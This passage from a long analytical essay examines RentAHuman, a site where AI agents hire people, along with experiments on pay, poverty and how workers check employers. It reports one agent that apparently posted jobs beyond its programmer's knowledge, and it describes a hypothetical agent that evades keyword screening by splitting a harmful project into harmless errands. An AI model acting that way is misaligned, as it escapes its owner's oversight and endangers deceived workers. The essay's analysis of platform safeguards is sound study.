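The study's abstract gives $25 as the price of the abusive tasks, but $25 is the median price of all tasks. In the four classes that contain 30 of the 35 abusive tasks, the median was $13 or less.

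The largest class is also the most doubtful. Seven of its 12 tasks asked people to telephone a public library, apparently to confirm its opening hours. Another asked someone to bring a cold soft drink to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 7:30 pm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) quotes more of that advert, in which the agent explains that "my human David" wants the drink. The request sounds like a demonstration or a joke. Mehta and Deshkumar count such errands because an agent able to order them could also order a photograph of a guarded building. That is a fair point about what the site makes possible, but it does not make the library calls abuse. One task in the class was more worrying because it asked workers to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person.

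There is little evidence that an agent acted against its owner's wishes. Mehta and Deshkumar give two possible cases, the soft drink and an account called "Cursor Agent", apparently a programming assistant, that posted seven software and design jobs. They suggest that the programmer using the assistant may not have known about the posts. If so, the agent went beyond its instructions to finish its assigned work, which is far short of the conspiracy Karnofsky describes.

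### An employer labelled "human"

RentAHuman labels each task with the type of employer. In February the label was "human" for 300 of the 303 tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar report that this included all 99 tasks posted by programs, although elsewhere they describe one bot account as labelled "other". Workers could not use the label to tell whether they were working for a person, and it left them worse off than having no label because it wrongly identified programs as human.

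Some of the employers' names were a better clue. Names such as "Claude", "Clawdia" and "OmegaAI Bot" openly suggested that the accounts were software, and one agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, writing "I need a body". But posters can change their names at will, and the busiest MCP account appeared as "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor".

Labelling had improved by 31 May, when YeckehZaare collected 981 listings for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), all but one of them from RentAHuman. After he removed adverts and other posts that offered no work, 779 tasks remained, of which the site labelled 71 (9 per cent) as coming from an agent or bot. Half of those 71 came from one display name, and the label still depends on what users declare or the platform assigns. In February, programs posted 24 per cent of tasks after launch week. If they posted the same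 share in May, well over half of their tasks were unlabelled.

Workers had to reveal far more than employers did. Of the 779 tasks, 31 per cent required evidence of the worker's identity and 24 per cent involved signing in to, verifying or posting from an outside account. The same imbalance exists on data-labelling platforms, where workers show a passport to clients whose identity they do not know. A hidden employer could use such requirements to collect the identities and accounts it needs from people who think they are only proving that they did the job.

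Accurate labels would have answered the TaskRabbit worker's question about whether his employer was human, and Mehta and Deshkumar recommend making them compulsory. They also want the site to show whether each task was posted through the website or by a program. But a worker who knows the employer is software may still not know what the work is for. Someone who brought a soft drink to a club for "Clawdia" knew more or less who had hired her and did no harm. The plainest case of impersonation was posted by a person using the website, who offered $60 an hour to pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings, so an accurate "human" label would have been no protection.

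*From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that workers whose assignments came from an AI system tended to treat its output as correct, and that compliance became the default. These workers knew which company employed them, which may be why they trusted the system. Workers might trust a stranger's AI agent less, but neither study of RentAHuman asked workers what they thought of their employers.

### More willing people than work

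RentAHuman reported about 539,000 registered workers when Mehta and Deshkumar collected their data. The 303 tasks in the data had 12,049 paid places, or one for about every 45 registered workers. Most of the places were in a small number of bulk jobs, some of which offered 500 people a dollar each.

Registering is free, so the number of registered workers may mean little. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reported that in the first days the site claimed more than 70,000 workers, while researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Applications are better evidence, because people make them one at a time. Mehta and Deshkumar give the total as 50,953 in one place and 29,953 in another. The second is probably right, because it equals the sum of their figures for each route and matches the percentages beside it. Even with this lower total, there were 2.5 applications for every place, with a median of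 29 per task.

Hardly any of the applicants got work. The study's text gives 295 filled places, but a table gives a fill rate of 0.8 per cent, which would mean about 96. Depending on which totals are right, between one in 100 and one in 530 applications led to a job. The true number may be higher because the site's records are poor. Of 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 showed no place filled. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many employers take the work and close the task without paying. One of them tested this by following an Instagram page for a task and sending proof, and got no reply or payment. This was only one trial, and some of the 35 posters may have given up.

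People also applied for tasks that looked dishonest. A request to create new email accounts in bulk drew 87 applications, help with login codes drew 79, and a post from the same employer as the interview impersonation drew 72, all well above the median of 29. The tasks paid reasonably well and applying carries no commitment, so some applicants may have meant to ask questions later. Still, these employers had plenty of candidates despite obvious warning signs. The email task accepted only people in the United States.

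A job can attract many applicants and still not get done. Landes reports that 30 people applied for a $40 errand to pick up a parcel from the US postal service, but the errand remained undone. Russia's handlers also found it easier to find people than to find people who would finish the job.

The rush of new workers has since slowed. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a July commentary by an Iranian lawyer, put the number of sign-ups at more than 776,000, and the site's home page gives an only slightly higher figure, more than 787,000 profiles. YeckehZaare found that just over half of the tasks in his May sample had already been cancelled. One rival site had a single listing and another had none, and both were still almost empty in August. RentAHuman's home page is aimed at ordinary customers as well as agents, and offers people who will hold up signs on street corners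 or test apps. So far, at least on public sites, AI agents have created too little work to employ more than a small fraction of the people who signed up.

### Would simple rules catch the bad tasks?

Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that the site was screening tasks in February, so they wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the sample. The rules checked for wording about creating accounts, shared passwords, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, and paid social media follows. They also checked for payment or contact outside the site and for large numbers of places at low pay. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 tasks, and Mehta and Deshkumar judged 51 of these abusive and one innocent.

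This apparently excellent result comes from an easy test, because the rules were written after the same 303 tasks had been read and labelled, when it was already known what they had to catch. Two tasks that one coder had thought borderline became confirmed abuse after the rules flagged them, which removed two possible errors. The paper also reports 51 abusive tasks but only 35 in the six classes, and does not explain the other 16.

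YeckehZaare's work suggests how well keyword rules work on tasks their author has not sorted by hand. He wrote rules to detect the kinds of proof that employers demanded, then had people read every listing. The readers found 241 tasks that required evidence of identity, but the rules had found only 25 of these. He was looking for something different, but on the same site and in the same sort of text.

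Screening would still be worthwhile, because it costs little and easily stops someone who explicitly asks for 100 new email accounts. The rules would be less effective against an employer that words its adverts carefully, as a capable AI system could, and least effective against one that divides a harmful project into innocent errands, as Russian handlers did in Kharkiv. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical agent that learns a person's daily routine by paying several strangers to note one ordinary fact each. No single advert would break a rule, so the site would have to compare tasks from the same employer, or from several accounts that seem linked. Mehta and Deshkumar also propose measures that do not depend on wording, which are to limit how fast an account can post and to require a person to approve any task with many places or high pay.

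### Who is responsible for what an agent orders

If an agent hires someone to commit a crime, it may be hard to hold anyone criminally liable. Criminal liability usually requires a guilty mind, which the law does not recognise in software. The agent's owner may have asked for something lawful and never seen the agent's instruction to the worker, and the worker may not have known what the task was for. Krook calls the result a responsibility gap, a term he borrows from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He considers three cases, in which an agent goes beyond a lawful request, an anonymous user's intentions are unknown, or a team of agents hires people for a user who did want a crime committed.

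Krook expects a worker's guilt to depend on what the worker knew. Under the principle of the innocent agent, the law treats a person who unknowingly carries out another's crime as the planner's instrument. This protects deceived workers but gives workers with suspicions a reason not to confirm them. Vladyslav S., the lookout in Kropyvnytskyi, faced a lighter charge than his friends because he allegedly did not know who was paying.

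Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. He would add offences for people who knowingly get round an AI system's safeguards, and make developers liable for harm to the public. He rejects punishing the AI agents themselves as impractical.

Strict liability for workers would make some of them more careful, but it would be unfair to those who had no way to find out more, whom a hidden employer would prefer to hire. It might also scare workers out of reporting what they had done, as Lebanon's ban on contact with Israelis may do. Holding the agent's user liable seems more promising, because the user chose to give the agent money and can limit what it buys.

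The JURIST commentary raises a more common problem, whom an unpaid worker can sue. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the worker's contract might be with its developer, the account owner or the platform. The lawyer also asks whether these workers are employees. Courts have disagreed about Uber drivers, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that they were workers entitled to the minimum wage, largely because Uber controlled their work closely. The same argument might be stronger when an agent specifies every detail of a task. Until courts decide, a worker with no savings bears the whole risk of not being paid.

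### Does it help if the workers are poor?

Nobody has published a breakdown of RentAHuman's workers by country. Its home page mentions profiles in more than 100 countries, and Futurism reported that within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work, including one from Pakistan, had filled the task board with adverts for themselves. In October 2026 the Argentine news site iProfesional was still introducing the platform to its readers, in *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, and warned that the jobs are usually short.

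The locations of the tasks are better known. In February, 36 were in the United States, 15 in Pakistan and seven in Canada, and the rest were spread across 43 other countries or open to anyone. Pakistan may rank second partly because jobseekers like the one Futurism quoted posted offers of their services as if they were tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar judged that 91.7 per cent of the tasks could be done remotely and that only 14 required a person on the spot.

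An employer with one of those 14 must hire someone nearby at a price that person will accept, so poverty elsewhere doesn't help. This is a minor obstacle for a small errand, because at $40 the difference between an American's pay and a Venezuelan's is trivial to anyone with a serious purpose.

AI agents may hire people for in-person work more often than human employers do. In YeckehZaare's sample, 75 per cent of the tasks labelled as coming from agents or bots involved some physical action, compared with 45 per cent of those from people. He treats this only as a hypothesis, because so few accounts posted the agent tasks and many of those tasks were the same kind of research fieldwork. The pattern makes sense, though, since software can do most screen work without help. If it holds, AI systems will have less use for cheap remote workers as they get better at remote work, and where a worker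 lives will matter more.

Workers in poor countries would be most useful for bulk remote jobs. A dollar for following a page is not worth an American's time, but it is more than Venezuelans on Remotasks earned in an average hour, which was about 90 cents. Even for these jobs, employers often want something that workers in poor countries cannot supply, such as American email accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes workers in India and the Philippines who get around such barriers by buying European or American accounts to reach better-paid data work.

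Some tasks have to be done in a poor country. Krook found a RentAHuman listing for an assessment of a high school in Haiti. An employer who wanted information from such a place would find people there with phones and few other ways to earn, and a small fee would buy a lot locally. Local hardship would make hiring cheaper, but the employer would be hiring in Haiti because the school is there.

The site excludes some of the people hit hardest by economic isolation. The JURIST author registered from Iran and learned that bounties were not available there. Early reports described payment in cryptocurrency, but by July he found that the site used ordinary cards and bank transfers, which exclude people whose banks are under sanctions or cut off from foreign banks. An employer who wanted those workers would have to deal with them elsewhere. In February, employers on 18 tasks were already asking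 workers to arrange contact or payment outside the site, through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram.

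## What experiments show about pay, need and checking an employer

A jobseeker who is unsure about an employer has to decide whether checking is worth the trouble. Suppose a stranger offers her $300 for a month's work. Nine in ten such employers pay, and the tenth is a fraud who would leave her $100 worse off. She can find out which kind this one is by spending $20 worth of time and phone data. If she turns the job down, she is left with her outside option, the best she can do without it.

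Let w be the pay, L the loss, q the chance that the employer is bad, c the cost of checking and b the outside option. A worker who accepts without checking gets (1 − q)w − qL on average, or $260. One who checks and refuses a bad employer gets (1 − q)w + qb − c on average. One who ignores the offer gets b.

| Outside option | Accept blind | Check first | Ignore the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | **$260** | $254 | $40 |
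| $200 | $260 | **$270** | $200 |
| $290 | $260 | $279 | **$290** |

A worker who would otherwise accept without checking gains from a check only if the employer is bad. She then avoids the loss and is free to earn her outside option, so checking is worthwhile when q(b + L) exceeds c. A worker who would otherwise ignore the offer gains from a check only if the employer is honest, so checking is worthwhile when (1 − q)(w − b) exceeds c. With these numbers, people accept without checking if their outside option is below $100, check if it is between $100 and about $278, and ignore the offer above that.

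A collapse that cut a worker's other income from $200 to $40 would stop her checking an employer, even if she were as cautious by nature as before. She would have less income to go back to, so spotting a fraud in time would save her less. But a fall from $290 to $200 would make her start checking an offer she used to ignore.

In this example, higher pay does not stop anyone from checking, because the bad employer pays nothing. But a hidden employer who wants a courier or the use of a bank account may well pay on time. Suppose he pays the $300, but the work later costs the worker $400 in fines, leaving her with a net loss of $100. If he raises the pay to $350, her net loss falls to $50, and people with outside options of up to $150 accept without checking. So higher pay discourages checking if the bad employer really pays it.

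### Where the arithmetic fails

The example assumes that checking always exposes a bad employer. If it exposes only some of them, fewer people should check. With the numbers above, a check has to catch about 56 per cent of bad employers before anyone would spend $20 on it. RentAHuman labelled programs as human, so checking the label would not have helped workers there.

Workers also have no reason to check an employer, however much they earn, if they don't suspect that bad employers exist. Most of the scam-compound survivors in the UN's survey had not known that such compounds existed.

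The example also treats a loss of $100 as equally bad for everyone, but poverty can make people more careful if a mistake would ruin them. A worker with an outside option of $40 might miss rent and meals if she lost $100, and so dread it as much as a richer person would dread losing $200. Checking would then be worth $24 to her, more than its $20 cost, so she would check.

The cost of checking also differs between people. Someone whose work pays almost nothing gives up less income by spending an hour searching for a company's name, though internet access may cost more than before. But delay costs the poor more. If checking carries a one in ten chance of losing the job to somebody quicker, that risk costs the worker with $40 about $23 and the worker with $200 about $9. A recruiter who hurries applicants therefore puts the most pressure on those who need the job most.

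Only observation can show whether economic collapse makes workers check employers less. No published experiment appears to have made the same suspicious job offer to people in a collapsed economy and in a prosperous one. Researchers have instead varied pay, information or income, mostly in countries whose economies had not collapsed.

### Paying people to run an unknown program

Christin, Egelman and colleagues, in *It's All About The Benjamins*, measured how much strangers wanted for running software that might have been harmful. In September 2010 they posted a task on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, that offered to let people "get paid to do nothing". After accepting, workers learned that they had to download a program and leave it running for an hour. The description mentioned a fictitious "CMU Distributed Computing Project" but didn't explain what the program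 did. It ran a timer and sent back details such as which other programs were running. The researchers reposted the task every week for five weeks, raising the pay each time.

| Pay | People who viewed the task | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

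A fifth of viewers ran the program for one cent, and raising the payment to ten cents made no difference. Even at a dollar, more than half did not run it, as far as the researchers could tell.

The workers had some reason to trust the task, because they all clicked through a consent form for a research study, and such studies are common on Mechanical Turk. But a few minutes of searching would have raised doubts, since the download came from a privately registered site and Carnegie Mellon University's websites did not mention the project. Half of the downloads were of a version that asked for full control of the computer. This request set off a Windows warning on newer machines, but the warning had no measurable effect. Only 17 of the 965 people who ran the program used a virtual machine, an isolated copy of an operating system that would have limited any damage, and some of those may have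 been Mac users who needed Windows for the task.

Christin and colleagues found that workers on forums considered the task legitimate because it paid on time and antivirus software did not flag it. Neither fact was good evidence that the program was harmless, since antivirus software mainly recognises threats that somebody has already reported. Because the payment rose each week, people who saw the task later had more chance to read these reassurances, so some of the increase at 50 cents and a dollar may be due to the task's growing reputation. Venezuelan annotators also judged clients largely by whether they paid.

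Afterwards 513 of the people who had completed the task answered a survey for another 50 cents. About 70 per cent understood that running unknown programs from the internet was dangerous. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the danger of programs from Mechanical Turk at 2.43 on average in the three lowest-paying weeks and 2.92 in the other two. Christin and colleagues conclude that higher pay tempted people who should have known better, which would mean they knowingly accepted a risk. But the survey covered only people who had run the program, not those who recognised the danger and closed the page, so it cannot show how often knowing the risk put people off.

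The share of respondents from developed countries rose from 9.4 per cent at one cent to 23.4 per cent at a dollar. That fits a reservation wage, since few people in a rich country will work for a cent. But the exact percentages are doubtful, because Christin and colleagues also report that 30 per cent of all respondents came from the United States or Canada. Perhaps they used residence for one figure and nationality for the other.

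The study does not report how many Indian and how many American viewers ran the program at the same price, which matters more for the effect of need. It also did not test people in a collapsed economy. About 40 per cent of the respondents were from India, whose economy was growing quickly in 2010.

When the pay was one cent, 46.5 per cent of the payment codes that workers submitted were invalid, compared with 14.8 per cent when it was a dollar, and fewer workers kept the program running for the full hour. An AI system that needed people to follow instructions would therefore have a good reason to pay more than the lowest wage that attracted applicants.

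### Higher pay and the search for encouragement

Many countries limit payments for taking part in medical trials or donating eggs, partly for fear that large sums make people overlook the risks. Ethicists call this undue inducement. *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (Ambuehl, 2024) separates two claims within this idea. The first is that higher pay distorts what people find out about an offer, and the second is that this harms them so much that the law should allow the transaction only at low pay.

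In one experiment, 671 American students were offered either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. The students knew the sum was set at random, so a large offer was no sign that the insects were especially nasty. Of these students, 400 could first watch a video, either "Why you may want to try eating insects" or "Why you may not want to try eating insects". The encouraging video was chosen by 81.2 per cent of those offered $3 and 88.7 per cent of those offered $30. Raising the pay increased the share of offers that students accepted by 33 percentage points among those who could watch a video and by 23 points among those who could not. That difference suggests the videos strengthened the effect of the money, but it was not statistically significant.

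After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then name the lowest sum for which they would eat them. If a student had agreed to eat them for $30 but now wanted $45, Ambuehl counted the decision as a mistake that cost her $15. About a fifth of decisions at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30, because the larger payment made up for more disgust. Another measure allowed for the possibility that the offer itself had influenced the sums students named. By that measure, higher pay increased both losses and gains, but Ambuehl still found no way of weighing them that would justify allowing the $3 offer while banning the $30 one.

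A second experiment had 406 participants in Germany, 58 in the main version and 348 in extensions. In the main version, each person was offered a payment of between €20 and €80 to take a 50 per cent risk of losing €100. Before deciding, they chose one of two computerised advisors to hear from. The Bold Advisor always recommended accepting when no loss was coming, and half the time when one was. The Cautious Advisor always recommended refusing when a loss was coming, and half the time when none was. Higher pay raised the share who chose the Bold Advisor from 29.7 to 47.4 per cent.

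Ambuehl argues that a perfectly rational person would do the same, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose a participant keeps the payment even if the loss occurs. When the payment is €20, accepting wrongly costs her €80 and refusing wrongly costs her €20. If she always follows the advice, she gains €5 on average with the Cautious Advisor and loses €10 with the Bold one. When the payment is €80, the costs of the two mistakes are reversed, and she gains €35 on average with the Bold Advisor and €20 with the Cautious one. So a preference for encouraging information does not prove that money has impaired someone's judgement.

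At the higher payments, however, participants overestimated their chance of escaping the loss, putting it at 56.6 per cent on average when it should have averaged 50, and slightly more of their decisions were mistakes. But the gains grew much more than the losses. In a separate experiment, where people could search through a large amount of information, higher pay made them work harder to find out whether accepting was right, which is evidence against the simple idea that good pay makes people stop looking.

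These results apply less well to hidden employers. The participants were students in rich countries who knew that a university was running the experiment and that everything they ate had been produced for human consumption. Both videos and both advisors were available at no extra cost. A scam recruiter supplies only encouragement, and some survivors of the compounds checked their offers with friends who were lying. Preferring good news can be disastrous if the employer controls the sources, though it does little harm if they are all honest.

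*The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* accepts that large payments do not impair people's judgement of risk, but argues that they can still make a decision less than voluntary, and that this is a reason to limit them. The objection would seem to apply most strongly to people with almost no other way to earn a living. But a cap on pay would lower a hungry worker's wage without reducing their need, and a hidden employer would have no reason to obey it.

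Generous pay can also make people wary. *Pill or bill?* (Hoffart and Scheibehenne, 2019) cites earlier research finding that people associate higher rewards with higher risks. To remove this clue, Ambuehl told students that their payment was random. Scam gangs seem aware that high pay can arouse suspicion, since they have learned not to promise absurdly high salaries.

### Who accepts when checking is hard

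Higher pay also changes which people accept. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) offered 584 students in Cologne a series of gambles. Each gamble paid €2, €6 or €10 for accepting and carried an even chance of losing €12. Before deciding, students could check a list of solved sums, such as 23 + 45 = 68, for as long as they liked. If most of the answers were right, they would lose nothing, and if most were wrong, they would lose the €12. The lists had 25, 60 or 100 sums. The longer lists took more work to judge, partly because their right and wrong answers were more evenly balanced.

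Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased acceptance from 40 to just under 55 per cent when the list was short, and from 15 to over 60 per cent when it was long. People who can check easily end up nearly certain whether the gamble is safe, so a few extra euros don't change their minds, but people who find checking hard remain unsure, and the extra money persuades them to accept. The students who most disliked checking sums also responded more strongly to pay. The pattern disappeared when the researchers limited how much of the list students could inspect and told them how many of the visible answers were right, so it came from differences in how people looked for information.

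Ambuehl and colleagues note in a footnote that, in their theory, raising the payment is equivalent to lowering what a person gets by refusing. This is the closest link between these experiments and economic collapse. If the equivalence holds outside the laboratory, a collapse would have the same effects as higher pay did in Cologne. It would draw in the people who find employers hardest to investigate, and everyone would need less certainty before accepting.

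The equivalence depends on the worker receiving the money whether the offer proves good or bad, as the students did. It would hold for an intelligence service that pays its recruits, but not for a fraud who never pays. It also compares people who are otherwise alike. The participants were students who could have lost €12 without missing a meal. In a real collapse, the fear of loss may grow as people's alternatives get worse, which would lead them to check more.

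Pay should matter more and knowledge less where investigating an employer is difficult, as it is for Syrians who pay by the hour for internet access and get instructions in a foreign language. By the same reasoning, making employers easier to identify would reduce the pull of high pay, because hardly anyone has to guess about an employer when checking is easy enough.

### Does poverty make people less attentive?

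Poverty might also make workers less able to check an employer. According to scarcity theory, as described in *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025), people who are short of money have less mental capacity to spare and tend to concentrate on whatever they lack. Such a worker might study the pay closely and miss clues about who was offering it.

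The best-known evidence is a 2013 study by Mani and colleagues of Indian sugarcane farmers, who did worse on tests of reasoning and mental control before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. The difference was about as large as the effect of losing a night's sleep. Collins writes in *Scarcity* that critics argued the study's results appeared only when the researchers sorted people into "rich" and "poor" instead of using their actual incomes. The original team recovered the effect by pooling three experiments, which Collins thinks raises questions about how robust it is.

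Later studies of the same idea have had mixed results. The effect appeared among people in Zambia and Uganda, but not in Brazil or in a comparison of Americans before and after payday. In another Indian study, workers who received nearly a month's wages early made fewer attention errors than those still waiting. Critics of the harvest studies point out that farmers may do badly before a harvest because they are overworked and short of sleep.

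Szecsi and colleagues combined 14 experiments and natural experiments with 30,341 participants and could not tell whether money affects performance on mental tests. Their best estimate was an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations, or less than one point on an IQ scale. Experiments with unconditional cash payments gave moderate evidence for an effect, while comparisons around payday gave moderate evidence against one. *Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (2024) reports a much larger effect, of 0.29 to 0.58 standard deviations, but it included correlational studies, and education accounted for about 60 per cent of the effect. People with less schooling tend to be poorer and to score lower on such tests, whether or not money worries distract them.

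Even the larger estimate would be only indirect evidence about checking employers, because the participants were solving test problems, not judging suspicious offers. If scarcity does tire people, checking would take more effort, and the first example shows how that could lead a worker to accept an offer without checking. But an effect of less than one IQ point would hardly be noticeable beside a 40 per cent difference in what a worker could earn elsewhere.

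### Recruiters who will not wait

Job scams provide a more direct test of people's caution. Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams*, surveyed people at an Indian university and in its wider network. Of the 91 whose answers they used, 37 had received at least one suspicious job or internship offer in the past year. Eleven of those 37 described pressure to act quickly, and four of the 11 had paid the scammers, compared with none of the other 26.

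This is weak evidence that hurrying people stops them checking, because the study also reports that 16 of the 37 had paid. If that number is right, the comparison leaves out at least 12 people who paid, and including them might remove the link with urgency. Even if only four people paid, the result rests on their memories of an unpleasant experience, and people who lost money may recall being rushed more vividly. The survey was not an experiment, and India's economy had not collapsed.

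The study's account of task scams may be more useful. A stranger offers simple work such as rating products and pays small sums for it, then asks the worker to deposit her own money to reach better-paid tasks. Annotators and Mechanical Turk workers rely most on checking whether an employer pays, and the early payments defeat that check. According to US Federal Trade Commission figures quoted by Anagha and colleagues, reports of these scams rose from none in 2020 to about 20,000 in the first half of 2024. Reported losses to all job scams reached $501 million in 2024. These figures are American, so many people in a rich country are deceived too.

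### Ratings for recruitment agencies

People who badly need work use information about recruiters when they get it in a usable form. *Information, Intermediaries, and International Migration* (Bazzi, Cameron and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in 400 Indonesian villages that many women leave to work abroad, often as domestic workers or carers. In the median comparison village, more than 60 agencies were placing workers. Migrants are away for two or three years, so neighbours seldom know much about any one agency.

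The researchers surveyed about 7,000 women who had returned from abroad and graded the agencies on the women's experiences of training, working conditions and pay. In late 2015 they distributed the grades as a report card in some villages, a comic book about choosing a good agency in others, and both in a hundred. All 300 of these villages also got a leaflet comparing how women had fared with good and bad agencies. The researchers then followed 4,805 women who had said they were interested in migrating.

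Over the next four years the report card reduced the share of women who migrated by 4.4 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The women were still interested in going, but they avoided agencies without government approval, whose clients reported the worst experiences, and fewer left without an agency. Those who did migrate were better prepared and had better living and working conditions, though not better pay. The comic's effect on migration was smaller and not statistically significant, which suggests that naming the bad agencies had more effect than general advice to choose carefully.

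The median migrant earned more than six times as much as the median worker who stayed in Indonesia. Bazzi and colleagues calculate that women who received the report card gave up an average of $304 in expected earnings, about half a month's wages abroad, by migrating less or later. Despite the income gap, women turned down offers because of what they had learned about the recruiter, which suggests that people who need money badly can still care whom they work for.

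The trial did not take place in a collapsed economy. The women could be patient because more offers were likely to come, which might not be true in a collapsed economy. Bazzi and colleagues conclude that the ratings led women to search longer because they could recognise a better offer when it arrived. In the example at the start of this section, someone who earns $40 at home but expects another $300 offer soon has, in effect, an outside option well above $40, and may find it worth checking the employer. By contrast, Al Hammada's annotators in Lebanon could wait months between projects, and hardly ever refused one.

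Ratings also require an agency to have former workers. A fake company that has just set up its page has none to survey, and an AI agent can change its display name at will. A worker who treats the lack of a rating as a warning would have to refuse every new employer, including the honest ones.

### Farming, mining and a war next door

Giving people a better alternative can also change what they accept. The trial that comes closest to testing this in a collapsed economy took place in Liberia, which was recovering from two civil wars that had wrecked its economy, although the second had ended several years earlier. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, studied 1,123 men whom a charity considered the greatest risks to security. More than 70 per cent were former fighters, and 47 per cent earned some of their income illegally, for example by unlicensed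 mining or logging.

In an experiment in Liberia, researchers randomly chose 640 high-risk men to be offered three to four months of residential training in farming, with counselling, meals and basic literacy lessons. Graduates were also supposed to get tools and supplies worth about $125. The programme cost about $1,275 a person, according to J-PAL's *The Impact of Employment on High-Risk Men in Liberia*.

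Fourteen months later the men in the programme were farming about three hours more a week than the comparison group. They were just as likely to do some illegal work, but spent 18 per cent less time on it, from a base of nearly 16 hours a week. During the study, war broke out in neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire, and recruiters looked for Liberian mercenaries. Men in the programme took part in about 20 per cent fewer activities connected with recruitment, and were 40 per cent less likely to say they would fight for $1,000. These results rely on the men's own reports, and few men in either group had shown much interest in the war.

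Because of a supply failure, about a third of the graduates did not receive all their equipment, and the charity promised them an equivalent cash payment later. While they waited, these men cut their hours of illegal work by 32 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for those who got their supplies on time, and showed the least interest in fighting. J-PAL suggests that they stayed in their villages so as not to miss the money. Apparently a delivery problem decided who waited, rather than a lottery, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. If the result is right, a payment still to come affected the men's behaviour more than one they already had.

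The programme did not change the men's attitudes to violence or democracy, so having a better alternative seems to have made them less willing to do harmful work without making them disapprove of it more. But they already knew what unlicensed mining or fighting in a war involved, so the trial cannot show whether a better income would have made them ask more questions of an employer who hid the purpose of the work.

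Bad employers can also exploit the promise of future money, as the Ukrainian teenager Vlad's handler did by holding back most of his pay.
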